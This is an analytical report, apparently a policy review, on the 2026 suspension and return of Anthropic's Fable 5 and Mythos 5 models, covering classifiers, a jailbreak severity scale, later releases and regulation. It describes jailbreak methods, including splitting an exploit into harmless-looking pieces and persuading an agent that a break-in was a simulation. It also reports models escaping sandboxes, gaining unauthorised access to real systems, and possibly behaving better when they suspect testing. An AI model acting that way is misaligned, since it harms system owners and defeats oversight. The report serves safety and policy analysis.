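Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts at the time, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

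Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees without a licence. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

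Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. That makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because they knew who the approved organisations were. Limiting access to those organisations also brought the government close to Anthropic's position in April, when the company gave its best model only to defenders it had selected. In June, however, the government approved each organisation.

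Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by them, a phrase that implies something had changed, but he did not say what. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own apps and developer platform, and customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds got it back a little later.

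The foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve them, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government about expanding access to its other American and international partners, so the government kept some influence over who could use the model.

### The retrained classifier

While the models were off, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. As before, when a request is blocked, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5.

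That figure covers one known technique. Anthropic did not publish how the classifier performs on variations of it, and the original bypass was a small change of wording. Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit, so a blocked user may well get much the same answer. The new classifier therefore matters only for code with flaws that Fable 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. Anthropic said that the Amazon report contained no such flaws.

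Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests she was wrong on the first point, but the new classifier's side effects support the second. Anthropic admitted that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which widened a safety margin that was already unusually large. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in a newsletter whose publisher sits on Amazon's board, reports complaints within days about restricted coding and blocked questions on basic biology. The biology complaints probably had little to do with the new classifier, because Fable 5 had refused almost all biology questions since its launch.

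Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the only public official technical judgement on Fable 5's safeguards, and it comes from Anthropic's account. CAISI does not appear to have published how long it tested, what it tried or whether any of its attempts succeeded.

If Anthropic reported CAISI's judgement accurately, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because CAISI is part of the department and thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick issued his order. CAISI may have formed this view only afterwards, or officials may have thought that even strong safeguards left too much risk with a model this capable. Outsiders can't tell without CAISI's own report. A later test from outside the government also suggests strong safeguards. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard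 Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,500 attacks in July produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, although the test was not designed to find narrow bypasses like Amazon's.

### What Anthropic promised the government

Anthropic also made four commitments on 30 June:

- **Access before release.** If a model materially advances abilities that matter to national security, government testers will get early access to it and to its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
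- **Sharing information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and let it test the new safeguards. It will also join the clearinghouse that the executive order set up to coordinate the finding and patching of software flaws.
- **Joint research.** Anthropic will assign teams to shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
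- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The first commitment usefully goes further than the executive order, which directs agencies to test what models can do but doesn't mention testing safeguards. The dispute over Fable 5 was about whether its safeguards worked. A capability test of the underlying model would have confirmed that it was very good at hacking, which everyone already knew.

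However, early access might not have prevented the suspension. Anthropic says it had worked with the government to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, yet Amazon still found something new within days of the release. The promise to share information addresses the officials' main complaint more directly, which was that Anthropic had dismissed the finding. They had heard about it from Amazon. Under the new arrangement, they should hear about such findings from Anthropic, along with what it plans to do.

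The commitments are loosely worded. Anthropic did not say how early it would give access, how quickly it would report a jailbreak or which jailbreaks counted as significant. It also did not promise to delay a release if the government's testers objected, so that decision stays with Anthropic unless the government uses export law again. In its statement of 12 June, the company said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

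### A scale for jailbreaks

One problem in June was that "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trivial slip to the complete failure of a model's safeguards. Software security has a standard scale for the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but jailbreaks had no equivalent. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

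An assessor first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Highest if it gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack does it work on? | Zero if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
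| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | Highest if it is public; zero if it takes months of specialist work |

The assessor then adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores on such a scale works roughly like multiplying the underlying dangers, which is sensible because a jailbreak that helps attackers twice as much and works on twice as many targets is about four times as dangerous.

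If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if the total seems to understate the danger, for example because the developer has no quick fix.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic gives a CJS-4 rating to a public prompt that turns off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack, and a CJS-0 rating to a jailbreak that produces a simple database attack found in common tutorials.

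#### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers take over servers remotely. Anthropic imagines two cases in which someone uses a jailbreak to make a model find it, one in December 2021 and one today.

In the 2021 version, no other tool can find the flaw, so the jailbreak gives an attacker a high capability gain. If the technique worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, so the jailbreak could still be rated near the top of the scale.

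Today, every scanner detects Log4Shell. The jailbroken model gives the same answer as before, but an attacker could get that answer from a free tool, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The assessor does not consider the other three axes.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, if one accepts Anthropic's finding that eight other models could do the same work. The bypass was easy to use and, after a week of press coverage, very easy to discover, but the rating would depend entirely on the capability gain. That gain would depend on whether the assessor considered the flaws Amazon tested or the hardest flaws the technique could have found. The draft is unclear about which to use, so the scale would not have resolved the main disagreement in June.

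#### A baseline that moves

It makes sense to measure a jailbreak against existing tools. If a criminal can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, blocking it on Fable 5 annoys many defenders without stopping any criminals. With a fixed baseline, a jailbreak would eventually count as critical even if it revealed only what any free program could do.

But a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview by June 2027. If that happens, a jailbreak that unlocked everything Mythos Preview could do in April 2026 might count as no capability gain. Attackers would have far more power than before, yet each new way of getting it would be rated only "informational" on the scale. Two developers with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model to show that their own jailbreaks added nothing.

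Five of the eight models that Anthropic used to show that the exploit was nothing special were its own. Each Claude model sold with some hacking ability makes the next one's jailbreaks look milder, even though Anthropic could restrict the older models. The comparison with Kimi K2.7 is much more convincing because that model is openly available and Anthropic cannot restrict it.

A better score would count only what attackers can get from tools that nobody can withdraw, such as models with public weights. It would also help to publish a second score measured against the tools available on a fixed date, much as OpenAI's rule on biological weapons compares its models with the tools of 2021. A developer could use the first score to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, and the second would show whether the overall danger was growing.

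The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since released the first version of a common industry scale, Kumari reports in *Explained*. The scale keeps the moving baseline. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four axes very similar to those in Anthropic's draft, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain counts for more than in the draft because it also caps the final rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

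#### Who does the grading?

Anthropic proposed its scale at the end of a dispute about a jailbreak of its own model, and the scale supports Anthropic's side. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the Amazon bypass was minor, but described the company as bidding to write rules that the whole industry might have to follow. Anthropic's draft names no independent assessor. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has an obvious reason to find that other tools could have done what the jailbroken model did, because that finding alone reduces the rating to zero.

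The rule against lowering a score does not help much with this, because a biased assessor would start with a low one. Involving Amazon, Microsoft and Google helps somewhat more. They sell Anthropic's models, but Microsoft and Google also develop competing ones, and Amazon had just shown that it would report a problem to the government. But all of them would benefit from a scale that rarely called for taking a model off the market.

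Even so, a written scale is better than having none, as in June, when Anthropic called the bypass minor, officials called it a threat to national security, and neither side had to say what would change its mind. With the scale, a critic can accept Anthropic's scores for breadth and discoverability but challenge its score for capability gain. To do so, the critic would need to see what the jailbroken model produced, and in the Amazon case only the companies, the government and Moussouris are known to have seen that.

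## July to December 2026: later releases and new rules

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. As in June, each pair is one Mythos-class model in two forms, with stronger safeguards on the public version. But Anthropic loosened many of those safeguards. By the autumn, OpenAI was also selling models that could probably hack at least as well as Mythos Preview.

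### What Fable may now do

| Activity | Fable 5, June | Fable 5.1, September | Fable 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching source code for flaws | Often blocked | Allowed | No change announced |
| Searching compiled programs for flaws | Often blocked | Blocked | No change announced |
| Writing exploits, penetration testing | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Basic biology and medical questions | Almost all blocked | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed |
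| Biological research | Blocked | Blocked | Mostly blocked |

The biggest change was that anyone could now use the model to find security flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, as Anthropic announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies ship most commercial software. It reasons that defenders usually have the source code for the software they protect and attackers often don't.

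That reasoning is weak for open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too, and thousands of reported flaws still had no known patch. A better justification is that people could already buy the same ability. In Anthropic's test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a basic memory error in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, an ordinary public model that Anthropic already allowed to search source code, did so in 79.4%.

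Mythos 5.1 was much further ahead at building exploits. In the same test, it gained complete control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. On the Firefox test, it built a full exploit in 98% of attempts, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore opened up the ability that was already widespread but kept blocking exploit building, where its best model still had a clear lead.

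Blocked hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has released two newer Opus models since. Anthropic probably kept Opus 4.8 for this because it is much worse at hacking than the newer models. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks over Opus 4.8, because the classifiers intervened in every hacking test it ran. That conclusion can't apply to searches of source code, which Fable 5.1 now does itself.

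Honest users also met fewer blocks. Anthropic said it expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 60% for Fable 5.2, and a drop of about 40% for biology. If the two cyber figures were comparable, only about 16% of the June blocks would remain. However, some of the first drop came from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier. R&D World also points out that Anthropic reported an 85% cut in blocks on basic biology questions without giving an absolute rate, so outsiders can't tell how often the classifier still misjudges such questions.

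#### The Opus models catch up

In April, Mythos Preview was far better at hacking than any Opus model, but by November that gap had almost closed. When Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities each model could rediscover, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off, and the older Mythos 5.1 found 78.3%. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote in which Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber tests.

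Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 to everyone and recommends it for everyday work. Without its safeguards, it can probably hack at least as well as the model Anthropic withheld in April. The public debate about releasing "Mythos-class" models had therefore become partly about what a model is called. An Opus model as capable as a Mythos-class one needs equally good safeguards, yet Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than Opus 5.

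#### New limits on copying and AI research

Anthropic also made distillation harder by stopping customers from editing Claude's earlier messages in a way that exposed its reasoning. The change applied to new developer accounts in September and to all developer accounts in November. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic had reported that the methods it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data collected for distillation by 90% to 99%.

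The second area was AI research. In June, Anthropic had planned to secretly weaken Fable 5's help with this work, then replaced that plan with visible blocks. For the 5.2 models, it disclosed that it had limited some research skills during training, such as improving the design of language models. The two 5.2 models share the same underlying model, so this limit also applies to vetted Mythos users.

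It does not necessarily apply to Anthropic. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the system card's statement that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. He adds that Anthropic has an even newer internal model. Jeremy Howard's objection in June, that the company keeps for itself what it considers too dangerous for others, has become stronger.

Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is below the automated-research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is a doubling of research speed, and METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. METR's estimate concerned the newer internal model, but Mowshowitz considers the two models close in ability. He is right that an estimate this close to the threshold, with a range that extends well past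 it, can't support a confident finding that Mythos 5.2 is below it.

### Access for vetted users

In September, Anthropic was still giving Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. Security professionals could not apply for Mythos models until October, when Anthropic added the models to its Cyber Verification Program.

Biologists got a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the government. It lifts the limits on professional biology but keeps the other safeguards. It was invitation-only at first, but by November Anthropic was asking researchers to apply. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many people or organisations either programme has accepted, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the demand the programmes have met.

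Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, may do more to meet that demand. It has run on Mythos-class models since September, and any business on the Enterprise plan can use it without passing the cyber programme's checks. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't direct the model to attack something else. This gives defenders much of the benefit with little of the risk, although volunteers who maintain open-source projects rarely have an Enterprise plan.

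The stronger model seems to help. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox, even though each earlier round had left fewer and subtler bugs. A security firm Anthropic did not name said every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Anthropic chose both testimonials, but Mozilla at least has a long record of publishing its fixes.

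### Who keeps the records

The rule that Anthropic keep all traffic for 30 days had annoyed many businesses. At the start of September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a replacement that keeps prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop attacks or the use of a stolen password, and send any alert to the customer.

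Nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find staff to deal with the alerts. A bank will probably take an alert about a stolen account seriously. The system is weaker if the customer ignores alerts or is itself the attacker. Restricting the system to eligible businesses reduces that danger.

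The larger weakness was that Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no stored records until the new system was ready. In November that system was still in private testing with a few companies, including Salesforce and Stripe. By Anthropic's own argument for keeping records, this left a gap in its defences for at least two months.

Competition may explain this. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, which gave Anthropic's business customers an alternative. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that data from customers who do not qualify is still kept for 30 days.

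### Jailbreaks since July

Anthropic says it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. This does not rule out jailbreaks rated "high", the next level down on Anthropic's scale.

Before the September release, three outside groups attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards:

- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker asked for help with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use topics. It got useful answers on two, both dual-use.
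- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete one by itself, and the testers found no universal jailbreak.

Trajectory Labs did get a working exploit in four sessions. Its testers split the job into pieces that looked harmless, such as a fix for a flaw and a test of the fix, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. A weaker model then supplied the missing steps. Anthropic's policy allows each of the pieces given to Fable 5.1, so the classifiers did not block them.

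Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help. That is believable, because the flaws were public and one was Log4Shell, which is well known to attackers. But like Amazon's test in June, this one doesn't show what the method could achieve against flaws that weaker models can't exploit. The natural defence is to look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, which was the purpose of the record-keeping.

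In June, AISI had made the most worrying progress towards jailbreaking Fable 5. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI did not test the 5.1 models before release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. AISI returned in November to test the model underlying Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic says the 5.2 safeguards are as robust as the previous ones, but nobody appears to have published what happened to AISI's unfinished jailbreak.

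Since July, anyone has been able to report a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. Anthropic does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how serious they were. Without those figures, the public evidence on jailbreaks comes mostly from tests that Anthropic commissioned.

### Misuse since July

No public report appears to connect a completed cyberattack to a jailbreak of Fable, though two come close. Anthropic wrote in September that over the previous few months it had seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models", from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but it didn't say which models the attackers used or how often they succeeded. In August, according to Mediasat, hackers attacked seven companies with Cursor's coding agent after getting it to treat the break-in as a simulation. The agent can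 run on models from several developers, and Mediasat does not name the one involved.

The trick that worked on Cursor matters for Anthropic, whoever made the model involved, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Fable's classifiers are supposed to catch such requests even if the model accepts the claim.

The lack of known attacks is mildly encouraging, because the models have been on sale for five months since the suspension ended and attackers have had good reason to try. But a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used, and the companies that could tell publish little.

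The clearest known breaches involved Claude models but no malicious customer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and it planned an independent review with METR. It has linked its recent incident disclosures to its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Classifiers that screen customers' requests would do little to prevent such breaches.

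Newer models seem less prone to escaping a sandbox. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tests, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, the 5.2 models also remarked more often than other recent Claude models that they might be in a test, so part of the improvement could come from models behaving better when they suspect they are being tested.

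### Did rivals catch up?

Anthropic had forecast that many companies would match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI matched it earlier than that. At the US government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. It released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn.

On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models took over a simulated company network unaided in every run that finished. The network was hardened, and AISI had not planted any way to break in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the earlier model, never succeeded.

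The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. Even so, the result was a large advance on the small, weakly defended network that Mythos Preview had sometimes completed in April.

OpenAI rated both models Critical for cyber risk, the highest level in its framework, and AISI said its result supported that rating. OpenAI still sells GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with safeguards, as its framework allows. Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos likewise did not rule out a later release.

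Anthropic's own rating was milder. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, saying the model was getting closer to the upper tier but had not yet shown new methods of attack. In a comparison Anthropic published in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of cyber operations and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. According to a note, the two companies' models faced different tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of who is ahead.

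The word "many" in the forecast is harder to confirm. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 61.2% on a programming test on which Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%. Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, so Google's model may well have it too, but Anthropic's comparison contains no hacking scores for Gemini 4 Carbon. In early December, as the period Anthropic named was beginning, one rival had clearly caught up and a second probably had.

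The forecast also included a warning that some companies might release such models without safeguards. None of the leading American developers appears to have done so. They have settled on much the same approach, putting safeguards on the public model and giving vetted users fuller access. Anthropic can claim some credit for showing that customers will accept this, although OpenAI had already restricted its cyber-capable models before June.

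### Models with public weights

Alex Stamos had warned in April of a different danger, that models with public weights would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, or around October.

The best models with public weights are Chinese and remain some months behind the leading American ones. No published test appears to show that any of them can build exploits as well as Mythos Preview. One of them, Kimi K2.7, matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's June tests, but only on an easy task.

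This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Mythos Preview is now eight months old and the leading models have improved a great deal. A model some months behind GPT-6.2 Astra might not be far behind Mythos Preview. Distillation could also close the gap faster. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

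### What state laws require

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises all three, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | When it applies | Main demands | Would it have changed April to June? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | No, it already applied |
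| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Requirements similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | Not the dates, but perhaps what the public learned |

California's law is the easiest to judge because it was in force throughout the episode. It is why Anthropic has a written framework with cyber tiers. But the company decides what the framework says, and the law left both the April restriction and the June release to Anthropic.

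New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In June, officials complained that they had learned of the bypass from Amazon. The law's shorter deadline of 72 hours might not have applied, because a bypass that harmed nobody might not count as a critical safety incident. Even if it did, the government suspended Fable 5 after only three days on sale, so a report filed at the deadline would probably have come too late to matter. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 11 minutes at the rate of sales it reported in May.

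More importantly, the independent audit in Illinois might have used internal records to establish whether Anthropic's safeguards improved in the week before the June release or its standard fell. But a yearly audit would have reported this long after the release, and Anthropic had not set itself a minimum standard for resisting jailbreaks that an auditor could measure against.

### Amodei's November proposal

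Dario Amodei asked for much stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

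If a risk assessment had been required in April, it would probably have had to cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left out. Anthropic would have made the same decision, but its reasons would have been in a document that regulators could check. The company might also have had to write down what would have to change before a release, which it never did.

Outside testing could have changed the June decision. AISI was still making progress against Fable 5's safeguards when the model went on sale. A law that guaranteed testers a minimum amount of time, or required the developer to respond to their findings before launch, might have delayed Fable 5 by several weeks. Anthropic would already have complied with a law that only required someone to test the model.

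Amodei's version of the power to block concerns training, so it would have been of limited help in the June dispute, which was about a finished model on public sale. The Commerce Department would still have had to rely on export law, and Anthropic would still have lacked the clear legal process it asked for.

The waiting period would have had the most definite effect, but on Anthropic's staff rather than its customers. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If it counted as a much stronger model, they could not have used it to build its successor until some time between 25 April and 25 May. That could have delayed Fable 5 and Mythos 5, depending on how much Mythos Preview contributed to them.

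Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules to protect them from competitors. Required tests and resident evaluators are a heavier burden for a small developer than for Anthropic. But the waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest unreleased model.
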